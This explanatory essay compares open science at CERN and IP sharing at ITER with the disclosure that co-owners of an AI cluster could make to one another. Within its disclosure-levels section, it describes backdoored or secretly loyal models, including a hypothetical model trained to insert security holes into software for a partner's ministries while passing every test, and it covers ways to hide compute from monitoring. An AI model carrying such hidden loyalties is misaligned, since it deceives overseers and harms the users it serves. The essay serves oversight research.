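# Open science at CERN and ITER, trade secrecy in frontier AI, and what co-owners of an AI cluster could show one another

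## What would co-owners of an AI cluster need to know about one another's work?

An AI cluster is a large installation of specialised chips, wired together so that thousands can work on a single task. Companies use clusters to build and operate AI models, the programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that carry out longer tasks on their own. A model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

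Most of the chips in an AI cluster are used for training or inference. In training, a developer runs large amounts of text, images or other data through a model and adjusts the model's weights step by step until its outputs improve. In inference, the chips run the model with its weights to produce an output, such as an answer to a user's question. Any computing job on a cluster, whether training or inference, is called a workload. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure devices that would monitor AI chips, describes workloads in similarly general terms, as chips processing some data into different data.

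The same chips can do both, so the building reveals little about how they are used. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that determining how an owner uses a data centre is much harder than locating it. The buildings themselves are easy to find. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in operation in November 2026 is an Amazon site used by the developer Anthropic. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Epoch AI also estimates that the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

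Rivals already share some of these sites. Epoch AI lists both SpaceXAI and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2, but only SpaceXAI owns it. In a jointly owned cluster, several states or companies (the partners) would own the machine, each with a right to use it and a say in its rules, and an operator would run it day to day for them.

### Why anyone would own a cluster jointly

Money is part of the answer. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) projects that the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and counts cost-sharing among the reasons why even the United States might want partners. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means in that essay AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.)

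The larger motive is to keep any one partner from secretly using the machines to gain power over the others or the public. Forethought proposes spreading the project's data centres across the founding countries, with half the capacity in the United States, and giving the leaders of every founding member access to a kill switch. The project would encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The essay describes the plan as unfinished and probably wrong in many of its specifics, and concedes that more participants could make the secrets harder to guard.

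Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes what these devices are meant to prevent. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. A small group with exclusive access to AI that surpassed human experts in weapons design, strategy and hacking would need far fewer people. The paper identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely culprits. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a similar worry about models that a company uses internally, where outsiders may get no warning. Partners might want to guard against this risk, though both works base it on capabilities that AI may acquire and not on a coup that has happened.

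A proposal for a "CERN for AI", which would pool many countries' and companies' resources in one civilian project, has much the same aim. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage wants the project to let the world know that its technology "cannot be secretly misused by any organizations involved". One arrangement he considers is a joint venture in which companies share a power supply and physical security but keep separate chips.

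Joint ownership does not achieve this aim by itself. A kill switch and a vote on the rules are of little use to a partner who cannot tell when to pull the switch or whether the others are following the rules. This is hardest to tell when each partner runs its own jobs on its own block of chips, because partners then do not learn what the others are doing simply by working alongside them.

### Three meanings of openness

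Advocates of joint projects often ask that they be "open", a word that covers three different arrangements.

A project may publish its results to the world. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose founding convention obliges it to publish. Members of a project may instead license the intellectual property it produces to one another, as do the members of ITER, who are building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Or co-owners of a machine may let one another see what runs on it, which does not require them to publish that work or give one another any right to use it.

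A partner can offer any one of these without the others. It could publish an excellent paper on one model and never mention a second. It could license a patented cooling system to its co-owners and tell them nothing about the jobs run on the machines it cools. It could also let them confirm that a certain job was harmless without giving them a licence or permission to publish. Oversight of a shared cluster depends on this last kind of openness, so the records of CERN and ITER bear on it only indirectly, as evidence of what states and firms will disclose once they have paid for something together.

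### Four levels of disclosure

Suppose that partners A, B and C share a cluster of 100,000 chips. A and B are frontier developers, companies that train some of the most capable models of their day, and they sell competing AI products. C is a government that sells no AI products. A cluster of this size would have been among the largest two years ago. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site in September 2024 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that the largest in late May 2026 had the equivalent of about 760,000.

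The cluster can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. In June, A uses 20,000 of the chips to train a new model, A-7, that will write and repair software for paying customers. A can tell B and C about this job at any of four levels of detail.

| Level of disclosure | What the partner reveals | A's record of the June job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much computing it used | 20,000 chips from 1 to 30 June, or 14.4 million chip-hours |
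| 2 | What type of job it was | Training of a language model |
| 3 | Which model it was, what it can do and what the partner uses it for | A-7, a programming assistant for business customers, with its scores on tests of hacking skill |
| 4 | The code, data, weights and prompts themselves | The training program and its settings, the training text, the finished weights, and the prompts that staff and customers type |

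At level 1, C can compare the chip-hours the partners declare with the operator's measurements. If the three partners declare 60 million chip-hours for June and the operator measures 64 million, the unexplained 4 million are enough to keep about 5,500 chips running all month. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the register, and the data centre then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A gap is only a warning sign. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that it may mean a company tried to mislead auditors or lost track of its own activities.

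A count of computing hours can miss small-scale misuse. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because methods that rely on sampling and approximation may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. They acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a modest scale. If a partner declares its hours truthfully but misuses them, the declared and counted hours will still match.

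Level 2 closes one of these gaps. If A had recorded its 14.4 million chip-hours as inference for existing customers, the totals would still have balanced while A trained a model its partners knew nothing about. A reliable record of the type of job would expose the undeclared training run, but an outside examination of A's known products probably would not. Brundage and colleagues list undisclosed training runs among the things auditors miss when they spend a few weeks querying a particular system and take the company's other statements largely at face value.

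However, co-owners could learn little about a job's purpose from its type. Baker and colleagues mention large disinformation operations and cyber attacks as uses of AI that a check of public products would not reveal. Both would consist largely of inference, as does an ordinary chatbot service, so all three could carry the same label in a level 2 record.

At level 3, C would also learn the purpose of the work: that the June job produced A-7, whether A-7 is good at breaking into computer networks, and who will use it. C could then ask for limits on access before A used the model. But A writes this record, so B and C need some reason to believe it. They must know that the model tested is the one A runs, which Scher and Thiergart count among the main difficulties in evaluating another country's AI. The test may also miss capabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous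 Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that evaluators who can only put questions to a model get limited confidence from its answers, because they can try only a small part of all possible inputs and so the result depends on how skilfully they draw the capability out.

A hidden instruction exploits this limit. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes a basic backdoor as the result of training a model to behave maliciously when it recognises trigger phrases, and treats a secret loyalty as a more sophisticated form of subversion. Forethought likens a secretly loyal model to a human spy, since it appears to serve the law and the public while advancing the interests of a few people. If A trained A-7 to leave a security hole in any software it writes for C's ministries, the model could still get excellent scores on every test in the level 3 record, and a tester who never mentioned a ministry would notice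 nothing.

Investigators need level 4 to look for secret loyalties. Forethought advises developers to have their models, training data and code audited for such loyalties. Even an audit like this gives no certainty, and in the same essay Forethought expects detection to be very difficult, especially where the AI project is technically far ahead of its overseers. On the related problem of political bias, *AI Integrity* points out that developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens (fragments of text), so nobody can easily trace a bias back to particular training examples.

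Level 4 also covers several different things, which a partner could open separately. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigations by what the investigator can access. Some investigators have the weights, training data and training settings. Others have only the records of a model in use: logs, prompts, and traces of an AI agent's actions and tool calls. To find out whether A used its model for an attack, C would want the prompts and traces, and might never need the weights. If C were looking for a dormant hidden instruction, the logs could be useless, and C could need the weights and training data.

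### The overseer's questions and the competitor's

B also has a commercial interest in the same records. The size and dates of A's training run give B some idea of how much A is spending and when a new product may appear, so even level 1 has some commercial value. Level 3 would give B a good part of A's product plan, including weaknesses, and level 4 would give B the product itself.

Much of this material consists of trade secrets, which are valuable because they are not generally known and which their owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company that shows them to a competitor without safeguards may therefore lose both its legal protection and its lead. Among the most valuable are algorithmic secrets, unpublished methods that make training or running a model cheaper or better. Baker and colleagues list model weights, algorithms, and training and user data as highly sensitive. An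 auditor looking for a hidden instruction or a harmful use would search nearly the same things. The information most useful to an overseer may thus be close to what a competitor most wants. A and B oversee each other and also compete, so each has reason to demand this information from the other and to refuse to share its own.

The partners could not easily avoid this problem by settling for a lighter check. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of assurance for audits of frontier developers, which describe confidence in the auditor's findings and are separate from the four levels of disclosure. Audits at the two lower grades can find mistakes and negligence but are less likely to find deliberate deception, which co-owners who distrust one another would fear most. To rule out serious deception, auditors would need to be able to inspect, among much else, training data, weights and how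 the company has configured its deployed models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the two higher grades not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

Still, the overseer and the competitor want different things from the same files. C, as overseer, wants answers to questions such as whether A-7 contains a hidden instruction, and doesn't need A's method for training a programming assistant cheaply. B, as a competitor, wants that method. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* sketches one way to give C its answers without giving B the method. Devices beside the chips would issue verifiable "receipts" for the data the chips processed, and would combine them into more general statements about the job. The proposal acknowledges open problems, including how to stop a partner from disguising extra computation as training data. An inspector whom A, B and C all trusted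 might do similar work by hand, reading at level 4 and reporting to the partners at level 2 or 3. Without such a device or inspector, A and B could agree on whatever records were least burdensome to them, leaving C unable to judge how a machine it partly owned was being used.

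## What does CERN publish, and what does it keep private?

CERN's founding treaty dates from 1 July 1953 and came into force in September 1954. Article II, as printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960), limits the laboratory to research of a "pure scientific and fundamental character". It bars work for military requirements and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

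The treaty does not give the founders' reasons for pairing these rules, but the rules support each other. In 1953, eight years after the first atomic bombs, a state helping to pay for a joint nuclear laboratory could worry that a neighbour would use it to learn about weapons. It would also have had good reason to object if the laboratory published anything of military value. Once the treaty excluded military work, publication threatened nobody's defences. Publication also made the exclusion easier to believe, because physicists who must publish their findings would struggle to hide a weapons programme.

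Under Article III, CERN's members are to help exchange scientific and technical information, but no member has to share anything if it considers doing so contrary to its security interests. The duty to publish therefore covers what CERN produces, not what its members already know. It sets no deadline, and because it applies to results, CERN can keep drafts and work in progress private.

Many of the physicists who use CERN's machines work for outside universities and institutes, which the treaty does not bind. In its *General Conditions Applicable to Experiments at CERN*, CERN (2008) asks these institutions to "strive to publish" in open access journals. It also lets each institution use an experiment's data for its own scientific, non-military purposes.

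### Papers at once, data after years

CERN carries out its duty mainly by making its papers free to read. Under a policy adopted in 2014 and revised in 2017 and 2021, CERN requires its authors to publish all their original research open access. Anyone can read these papers for free, and can copy or adapt them if they credit the authors. The requirement covers every peer-reviewed research article, but CERN's *Open Access to Publications* exempts conference proceedings because they appear in so many different places. ATLAS, one of CERN's large experiments, had already adopted open access for its own papers in 2007. SCOAP3, a partnership of more than 3,000 libraries, funders and research centres, supports the main particle physics journals so that authors don't have to pay to publish in them.

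An author still needs permission before sending a paper to a journal. Under CERN's instructions to physicists, the head of the physics department or the research director may approve a paper, ask for more internal refereeing, or hold it while they consult the collaboration's management. If no answer comes within the time limit, normally a week, the author may submit the paper. Papers for journals such as *Nature* that are likely to attract wide public attention need the research director's approval.

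Data come out much later. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is CERN's largest machine, an underground ring in which protons collide inside detectors. A collaboration of universities and institutes runs each detector. In December 2020 the four main collaborations, ATLAS, CMS, ALICE and LHCb, unanimously endorsed a common policy on releasing their data. In that policy, CERN (2020) sorts data by how far physicists have processed them. (CERN numbers these steps from 1 to 4, but they are unrelated to the four levels of disclosure for a shared cluster.)

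| Kind of data | What outsiders can get | When |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Papers, with additional numerical data behind them | At publication |
| Teaching samples | Small, simplified datasets that are not good enough for research | Each experiment decides |
| Reconstructed data | Calibrated records of the particles in each collision, with software and simulations | First releases within about five years of the end of a run; everything when the collaboration closes |
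| Raw data | Representative samples at most | Each experiment decides |

Outsiders already had access to the first two kinds of data before 2020. Marshall (2026), in *ATLAS Open Data (and AI)*, says the collaboration routinely supplies the numerical data that accompany ATLAS papers. According to a talk by CERN (2023), the policy took about a year of discussion, nearly all of it about reconstructed data, which physicists need to make discoveries.

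CMS (2020) promises open access to its data after an embargo long enough for its own members, who built the detector, to "fully exploit" them. It normally releases half of its data six years after recording them, and the rest within ten years or once its main analysis has ended. But while CMS still plans to record more collisions of a similar type and energy, it releases no more than 20 per cent of the data from those it has already recorded. The common policy also lets any experiment withhold data while its members are still analysing them.

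Secrecy is much less of a reason for withholding the raw data. CERN says outsiders could do little with the full set without detailed knowledge of the detector and enormous computing resources. Even individual members of a collaboration don't have general direct access to it. The collaboration centrally processes the detector's signals into reconstructed data, which its members use instead. CMS may release its raw data after all data taking and analysis end, if it has the storage space.

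CMS also releases its software under an open source licence, so outsiders can run and change it. Under CERN's general conditions, institutions need only "consider" doing this with software they contribute to an experiment. ATLAS adopted a new policy on the openness and licensing of its software in February 2026 and a new data access policy in June, according to CERN's document server. CERN has also written an open licence that engineers can use to share hardware designs.

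CERN warns that even with this material, people outside the collaborations lack the "tacit knowledge" that members built up over decades of designing and running the detectors. It suggests that collaborations offer outsiders some form of association, which would let them work with people who have that knowledge.

### What the experiments keep from outsiders and each other

Until a collaboration announces a result, its members must keep it confidential. In a letter to newcomers, LHCb forbids them to discuss internal results with anyone outside the collaboration. Members who leave lose their access and may not use unpublished data for further work. Those who stay may publish on their own only if they rely on data that LHCb has already published, and they may not use software in which the rest of the collaboration has invested heavily. In its constitution, CMS (2015) requires members to get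 approval before sharing anything that draws on its raw data or software outside the collaboration. Even institutes that only supply computing or engineering help must keep internal information confidential.

A collaboration keeps much less secret from its own members. The CMS constitution opens every stage of producing and publishing a result to all members, and gives them the minutes of the collaboration's main boards. Such wide access makes secrets hard to keep. In April 2011 someone leaked an internal ATLAS note that claimed there were signs of the Higgs boson, the particle physicists most hoped to discover at the LHC. ATLAS keeps such notes in *ATLAS Communications*, a CERN collection open only to active ATLAS physicists.

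The note's abstract appeared on 21 April in the comments on a blog by Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University. It described pairs of gamma rays that might come from a Higgs boson with a mass of about 115 gigaelectronvolts. In a post about it, *This Week's Rumor* (2011), Woit guessed that it was either a hoax or a signal that would disappear on further analysis. *Leaks of Confidential Data Add New Challenge to Hunt for the Higgs* (Brumfiel, 2011) reports that anonymous CERN physicists soon confirmed that the note was genuine. The news then spread to the general press. On 4 May *New Scientist* reported that CMS, the main rival of ATLAS, had seen no such signal. This information was probably leaked too. ATLAS published its own refutation on 8 May.

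Guido Tonelli, who then led CMS, told Brumfiel that all 3,000 members needed access to the data, out of fairness and to make sure new findings were accurate. Even if he persuaded 99.9 per cent of them to obey the rules, he said, the remaining three people would be enough for a leak. He also said he would do little more than talk to a leaker if he found one. Some ATLAS physicists spent their Easter holiday checking the leaked claim, and one of them, Gordon Watts, feared for the collaboration's credibility. Adam Falkowski, a theorist outside ATLAS, thought the leak was inconvenient but did no real damage.

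A year later the two experiments kept their results secret much more successfully. In CERN's *Higgs10*, their leaders recall that by mid-June 2012 both collaborations had strong signs of the Higgs boson. The leaders updated each other almost daily but did not pass the other experiment's results on to their own colleagues. Only the two of them and Rolf Heuer, CERN's director-general, knew what both experiments had found. CERN announced the discovery on 4 July.

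This secrecy has a scientific use. ATLAS and CMS built different detectors to look for the same particle, so each can check the other. If physicists at ATLAS knew where CMS had found a signal, they might look harder in the same place, and a match between the two results would then be weaker evidence. Credit is another reason for the secrecy. Brumfiel describes a field in which thousands of scientists pursue a handful of discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize.

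The two experiments share unpublished work when they have a reason to. ATLAS recounts that, for their first combined search for the Higgs boson, each experiment prepared a file of its data in a private area of a shared platform. They then exchanged files, and each calculated the combined result independently before they met to compare. The work took almost ten months. Because they exchanged only what the combination required, they could check each other's calculations without sharing all their internal work.

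ATLAS also gives selected outsiders access to unpublished material under written rules. For example, it may want a theorist who wrote a collision simulator to help compare the program's output with real collisions. The physics coordinator can allow ATLAS members to show the theorist particular unpublished plots for up to two years, after checking that the plots are reliable and not sensitive. ATLAS formally asks the theorist to keep the discussions confidential and doesn't give them direct access to the data. An outsider who needs direct access must apply for a short-term association, which covers one described project and must be endorsed by the collaboration's executive board.

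### Patents and borrowed know-how

The experiments also use intellectual property that others own. A university might design part of a detector with a company's proprietary software, or contribute electronics that it hopes to sell later. Under CERN's general conditions, the university must first make sure that it has the right to share this property with the other institutions, and must tell them in writing about any restrictions on its use. They receive a free, irrevocable licence to use it only for carrying out the experiment, so the licence does not let them use the electronics in their own products.

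The institutions must also "strive" to make such property public, subject to the contributor's rights and with regard to its commercial potential. A supplier can therefore keep its know-how private even when that know-how helped to produce a published result. For example, a company that makes sensors for a detector need not explain how it makes them, although the physicists who use them to find a new particle must explain how they found it.

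Patents are harder to reconcile with the convention. An inventor who patents a device must describe it publicly, and in return can stop others from using it for some years. CERN could therefore patent an invention and limit who may use it, while still making the knowledge generally available. Article II does not mention patents or require CERN to let everyone use its inventions free of charge.

### What the computing grid records

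These rules don't cover what the experiments run on their computers. CERN's closest parallel to the oversight of a shared AI cluster is in the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), a network of computing centres in many countries that stores and analyses the experiments' data. Rival experiments use the same network, and in some cases the same centre.

According to WLCG's *Grid Accounting*, the grid produces a monthly report of the processor time, disk space and tape that each experiment used at each site. Sites send their processor records to a central portal run by EGI, a federation of computing centres. Around the tenth of the next month, the grid's staff collect the figures and ask each site's administrators to check them. Committees that review the experiments' computing then use reports based on these accounts.

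The portal records the number of jobs, the processor time they used and how long they ran. Users can sort the figures by country, site, experiment and number of processors, among other things, and EGI's *Accounting Portal* documentation explains how to download the entire record. The portal's menus do not let users sort jobs by type or purpose. The figures therefore meet level 1 of the four levels of disclosure, which is how much computing a partner used. A physicist at ATLAS could not use them to find out whether CMS had spent a month simulating collisions or searching for a new particle.

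LHCb needs more information than this to enforce its rule that members use its computing mainly for research that will lead to LHCb papers. If a member ran calculations for a private company on an LHCb account, the hours would count towards LHCb's total at that site. The collaboration would have to look at the job itself, or at records of its own, to discover the misuse.

Even a simple count of hours can be wrong. In a survey of its accounting tools, WLCG reports that the experiments do not rely on these tools for everyday work, and that ATLAS had found that errors could therefore go unnoticed for a while. ATLAS also noticed that some processors appeared to be more than 100 per cent efficient because of how some sites set up their machines. At a later meeting, WLCG staff identified a few sites whose use the portal had counted twice. But WLCG can check its central accounts against figures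 that the experiments keep themselves, and when its staff did so, the two agreed fairly well.

Co-owners of an AI cluster could similarly compare declared and measured chip-hours. But the grid's checks are meant to catch honest errors, so CERN's experience is little evidence of how well such checks would work against a partner who wanted to hide a job.

The grid will soon need to count more kinds of hardware. In June 2026, Corbett (2026) presented plans for a new accounting system that would cover graphics processors, the type of chip most widely used for AI, as well as ordinary processors and storage. Managers at the sites, the experiments and the grid as a whole could each check the figures. Corbett also mentioned adding measures such as energy efficiency and carbon emissions. These would still describe how much an experiment used, so they would bring the accounts no closer to level 2.

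CERN learns the general purpose of an experiment before it grants any beam time or computing. The group must submit a proposal to a scientific committee, and CERN's research board has to approve it. After that, CERN can safely count only the hours used, because a physicist who ran the wrong analysis would waste some computing time and endanger hardly anyone. A partner in an AI cluster could also declare a harmless purpose at the start, but the other partners would have much more to lose if it later ran something else.

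### A physics model built with a company

CERN may soon have to apply its open science practices to an AI model. On 15 October 2026 it signed a statement of intent with Mistral AI, a French company that develops large AI models. CNA reports that they want to build a "Large Physics Model" called Flare and train it on billions of simulated collisions. Flare would replace some of the specialised programs that now turn detector signals into records of particles. *CERN и Mistral построят фундаментальную модель физики на данных Большого адронного коллайдера* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that CERN hopes to use Flare to flag unusual signals and assess designs for future detectors.

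CERN would contribute its knowledge of particle physics, scientific data and large-scale computing, and Mistral would contribute its experience in training large models. Neither has announced a budget or a timetable. According to Inc. Russia, the statement does not oblige them to build the model or pay for it.

News reports of the agreement leave open who would own Flare's weights and whether anyone else could download them. Enrica Porcari, CERN's chief information officer, told reporters that the partnership would develop AI that could "serve the whole physics community and be shared". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, criticised companies that keep their advantages to themselves, and Mistral had already announced that it would release the weights of another new model later that month. These statements are encouraging, but they only express attitudes, and a contract might still let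 Mistral keep its training methods private.

The convention does not settle whether CERN must publish Flare's weights. CERN has to make the results of its experimental and theoretical work generally available, but it could argue that a paper about Flare is enough. A physicist elsewhere could then read how well the model identifies particles but could not run it. Even the paper might be incomplete if Mistral used algorithmic secrets in training. CERN's duty to publish would then conflict with a partner's commercial interests, which is unusual for CERN.

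### What openness costs the members

CERN's members have seldom lost much by publishing. Each pays according to its national income, and none sells physics results such as measurements of the Higgs boson, so a government loses no customers when a physicist in another country reads about a discovery it paid for. The convention excludes military work, where members would have lost the most by publishing, and lets them withhold information that affects their security. Physicists also get credit for their work by publishing it.

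Physicists who spent years building a detector do lose something if others analyse its data first, so the collaborations have written rules that give them a head start by keeping the data private at first. Under CERN's general conditions, institutions should also consider commercial potential before they publish. CERN's members accept a duty to publish when they lose little by it, or when they can delay publication until they would lose little. CERN is therefore a weak precedent for persuading companies to reveal work they depend on for income.

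Delayed release would also be of little use to the co-owners of an AI cluster. Physicists will learn just as much from a collision recorded in 2025 if they get the data in 2031, when CMS is due to release it. But if partner A used the shared machines for a cyber attack and partner C only found out six years later, C could no longer stop it.

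## How does ITER share intellectual property, and where does the sharing stop?

ITER's members have more to lose by sharing than CERN's do, because companies in several of them hope to sell fusion power plants.

ITER is an experimental reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France. Its members want to show that fusion, which releases energy by joining hydrogen nuclei, can work as a source of power. The seven members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the atomic energy community through which EU countries take part. They signed the founding treaty in Paris on 21 November 2006, and the Official Journal of the European Union published it as the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006).

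Some of these members are strategic rivals. The EU has imposed broad sanctions on Russia over the war in Ukraine and shut Russian state bodies out of its other research programmes. But Russia remains a member of ITER and contributes about 9 per cent of the project, according to mitk.am's *Ինչու է Մոսկվան դեռևս դեր ունի Եվրոպայի ITER միաձուլման նախագծում* (2026), an Armenian version of a Euronews report. Russia supplies a magnet coil that helps shape the hot gas inside the reactor, and gyrotrons, which heat the gas with electromagnetic waves. The treaty lets most members withdraw after ten years but has no procedure for expelling one.

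The members contribute mostly parts rather than money. They deliver about 90 per cent of the machine this way, according to slides shown at the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026). Europe bears five-elevenths of the total and each of the others one-eleventh. Each member's domestic agency orders the parts from companies and delivers them to the ITER Organization, the international body that is building the reactor and will run it. A magnet made in one country has to fit a vessel made in another, and staff in France may have to repair both years later. The members therefore have to exchange some technical knowledge whether or not they trust each other.

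According to the same slides, the seven members share all intellectual property, but the treaty commits them to less. Under Article 10, the members support "the widest appropriate dissemination" of intellectual property generated in the project, and the rules must apply equally to all of them. The ITER Organization must publish its scientific results or make them widely available, but only after a reasonable period for obtaining legal protection, such as a patent. Under Article 20, nothing in the treaty requires a member to transfer technology against its own export control laws. Europe could not license an invention to Japan and refuse Russia merely because of a quarrel with Russia, but it could refuse if European export law forbade the transfer.

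### Inventions made for the project

The detailed rules are in the treaty's Annex on Information and Intellectual Property. The Annex distinguishes between generated intellectual property, which comes out of work on the project, and background intellectual property, which either existed before the treaty came into force or was developed outside its scope. A company can therefore still create background intellectual property today, for instance in work for another customer. Either kind may include trade secrets and other know-how, as long as they are documented and kept confidential.

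A member, its domestic agency or a company under contract may own the inventions it makes for ITER (clause 4.1.1). A member must promptly notify all the other members of any generated intellectual property it owns and give them details (2.4). It must also license that property to them, on terms that depend on how they want to use it.

For publicly sponsored fusion research, the other members and the ITER Organization get a free, irrevocable and non-exclusive licence to the invention (4.1.2). Each member may pass this right on to laboratories in its own territory. The clause has no exception for trade secrets, so it covers a secret that a company develops while working on ITER just as it covers a patented tool.

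For commercial fusion, such as a power plant, the owner may charge for a licence but must offer it to the other members on terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else (4.1.3). The other members may sub-license it to their own companies. The clause sets no maximum price, so an owner could quote everyone the same very high price and still comply. Outside fusion, the Annex only encourages the owner to make commercial deals (4.1.4).

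Members must also keep records of the licences they grant and make those records available to the other members (4.1.5). Licences to third parties in non-member countries must follow rules that the ITER Council, on which all members sit, adopts unanimously (4.3), so any member can block rules it considers too generous. Licences remain in force if a member withdraws or the treaty ends (9.2), so a departing member and the remaining members can keep using the inventions they have licensed from one another.

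This last rule would have a serious drawback for a jointly owned AI cluster. If partner B had a lasting right to use partner A's training method, A could not undo the transfer when B left or broke the rules. A partner may accept that for a cooling pipe, but would be much more reluctant to accept it for a method its whole business depended on.

### Secrets that suppliers bring with them

Background intellectual property, such as the knowledge suppliers already had when they joined ITER, stays with its owner (4.2.1), but members must license some of it. If a supplier builds a patented invention into a part for ITER, the other members get a free research licence to it if it is needed to run, maintain or do research with the reactor, or if the Council decides in advance that it is needed (4.2.2). Those members may extend the licence to research institutes and universities in their own territory.

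Clause 4.2.2 explicitly excludes "confidential information such as know-how and trade secrets". A patent is already public, so licensing it reveals nothing new, but a licence that revealed a trade secret to public laboratories in six rival economies could destroy most of the secret's value.

The ITER Organization still needs some of these secrets. If a magnet fails, for example, the organisation's engineers may have to know how the supplier made it. The Annex therefore gives the organisation an irrevocable, free licence to use confidential background information to build, operate, maintain and repair ITER (4.2.3). The licence also applies where regulators require the information for safety or quality control. The supplier's documents must be clearly marked as confidential and covered by a confidentiality arrangement. The organisation may use them only for these purposes and must compensate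 for damage if it misuses them.

The other members get much less. If a public research programme in another member needs the secret, the supplier's side must use its "best efforts" to sell the programme a licence or supply the finished part, but it need not succeed (4.2.4). The supplier can meet this duty by supplying the part without revealing how it is made. For commercial fusion, a similar duty covers all background intellectual property, secret or not (4.2.5).

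Under the price rule in 4.2.4, members must get terms no worse than those the supplier offers third parties. The rule helps them less when the supplier has never licensed its secret to anyone, because they have no third-party terms to compare its offer with.

### A magnet maker improves its process

Suppose an Italian company wins a contract to make magnet coils for ITER. Its customer is Fusion for Energy, the agency in Barcelona that delivers Europe's share of the project. The coils contain superconducting wire, which carries current without resistance when it is very cold. Before it worked for ITER, the company developed a secret heating schedule that stops this wire from cracking. During the contract, its engineers add a slow cooling step that halves the number of coils they have to throw away.

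To protect the heating schedule, the company has to declare it as background intellectual property before signing the contract. Fusion for Energy's *Intellectual Property Provisions*, a set of model clauses for supply contracts, require this declaration and prevent the company from later claiming anything it left out. According to Fusion for Energy's *Guide to filling in the background declaration*, the company must state what kind of item it is declaring, how it protects the item, who owns it and whether it is confidential. The company could presumably provide these details without disclosing any of the schedule's temperatures.

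Sáez (2010), in *Intellectual Property and Information Issues*, warned Europe's fusion laboratories that anything they did not list as background would count as a result of the contract. Late additions need a justification. Grammatico (2013), in *Intellectual Property in the ITER Legal Framework*, explains that a domestic agency's contractors must declare any secrets and agree on them with the ITER Organization before the agency awards the contract. The company cannot wait until it has written its reports to mark them confidential.

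The cooling step is generated intellectual property because the engineers devised it while carrying out the contract. The company must report it to Fusion for Energy without delay. Under the model clauses, the company and the agency then own it jointly in equal shares. In another version of the contract, which Fusion for Energy has presented to suppliers, the agency owns the new results and the company keeps only its background intellectual property. Either way, the other members have a right to license the cooling step.

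The table shows how this would work for five possible users, assuming that ITER needs the heating schedule to operate or repair the coils.

| Possible user | Heating schedule (secret background) | Cooling step (generated during the contract) |
|---|---|---|
| The ITER Organization | May see and use it in confidence to build, run, maintain and repair ITER | Free licence for publicly sponsored fusion research |
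| A public fusion laboratory in China | No right to see it; Europe must use its best efforts to provide a paid licence or finished coils | Free use for research, through China's licence |
| A fusion company in the United States | No right to see it; Europe must use its best efforts to make coils or a licence available | Paid licence, on terms no worse than others get |
| A maker of hospital scanners in Japan | No right to use it; the treaty only encourages a deal | No right to use it; the treaty only encourages a deal |
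| A fusion company in the United Kingdom, outside ITER | No right to use it | Only under rules that the Council adopts unanimously |

The two columns are hard to separate in a real factory. The cooling step may only work on wire that has gone through the secret heating schedule. The Chinese laboratory would then have a free licence to half a method, and would still have to buy the other half or finished coils. The company also risks revealing part of the heating schedule, because a full description of the cooling step might include the temperature at which it starts. The Annex defines an improvement as a technological advance on existing intellectual property, but sets no separate rule for an improvement that is inseparable from an older secret.

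The company also has a reason to falsely claim that it found the cooling step while working for another customer, because the step would then count as background and the free research licence would no longer cover it. Fusion for Energy tries to prevent this by comparing the declaration from the start of the contract with the list of new results at the end. Under the model clauses, if the company applies for a related patent within 24 months of completing the contract and without the agency's agreement, the invention also counts as a result of the contract unless the company can show that it arose independently.

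The agency can use this presumption against a company that applies for a patent, because the application leaves a public record. If the company keeps its improvement secret instead, the agency would have to find out from factory records, employees or an unexplained fall in the number of rejected coils. ITER's rules therefore rely heavily on suppliers to report their own secrets honestly, much as the co-owners of an AI cluster would have to rely on the partner who wrote a level 3 record.

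### What happens in practice

According to the ITER Organization's *Intellectual property*, an Intellectual Property Board supervises all this at the organisation, while a Publication Board oversees the publishing procedure. The organisation asks its suppliers for the same sort of declaration as the European agency does. The ITER Organization's *Declaration of Background Intellectual Property* (2024) states that signing the form doesn't transfer ownership. Even a supplier with nothing to declare has to sign and return it. The form discloses the supplier's background intellectual property to the ITER Organization and any other contractor involved, so competitors may learn that a secret exists without learning what it is.

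*The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a central database of publications, licences, and declarations of background and new intellectual property. Domestic agencies and contractors use it to tell the rest of the project what they have. Specialists from each domestic agency have met ITER's experts every year since 2009 to discuss the database, publications and each member's progress.

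One entry in the database concerns a clamping jig for assembling power converters in South Korea. With the jig, one person can do a step faster than three people used to do it by hand. The ITER Organization describes the invention as patented and open to the other members, which in nearly every case receive such rights through free, irrevocable licences. The other agencies could use the jig because they have converters or similar equipment to assemble, and the inventor gives up little by sharing it because the patent has already made the design public.

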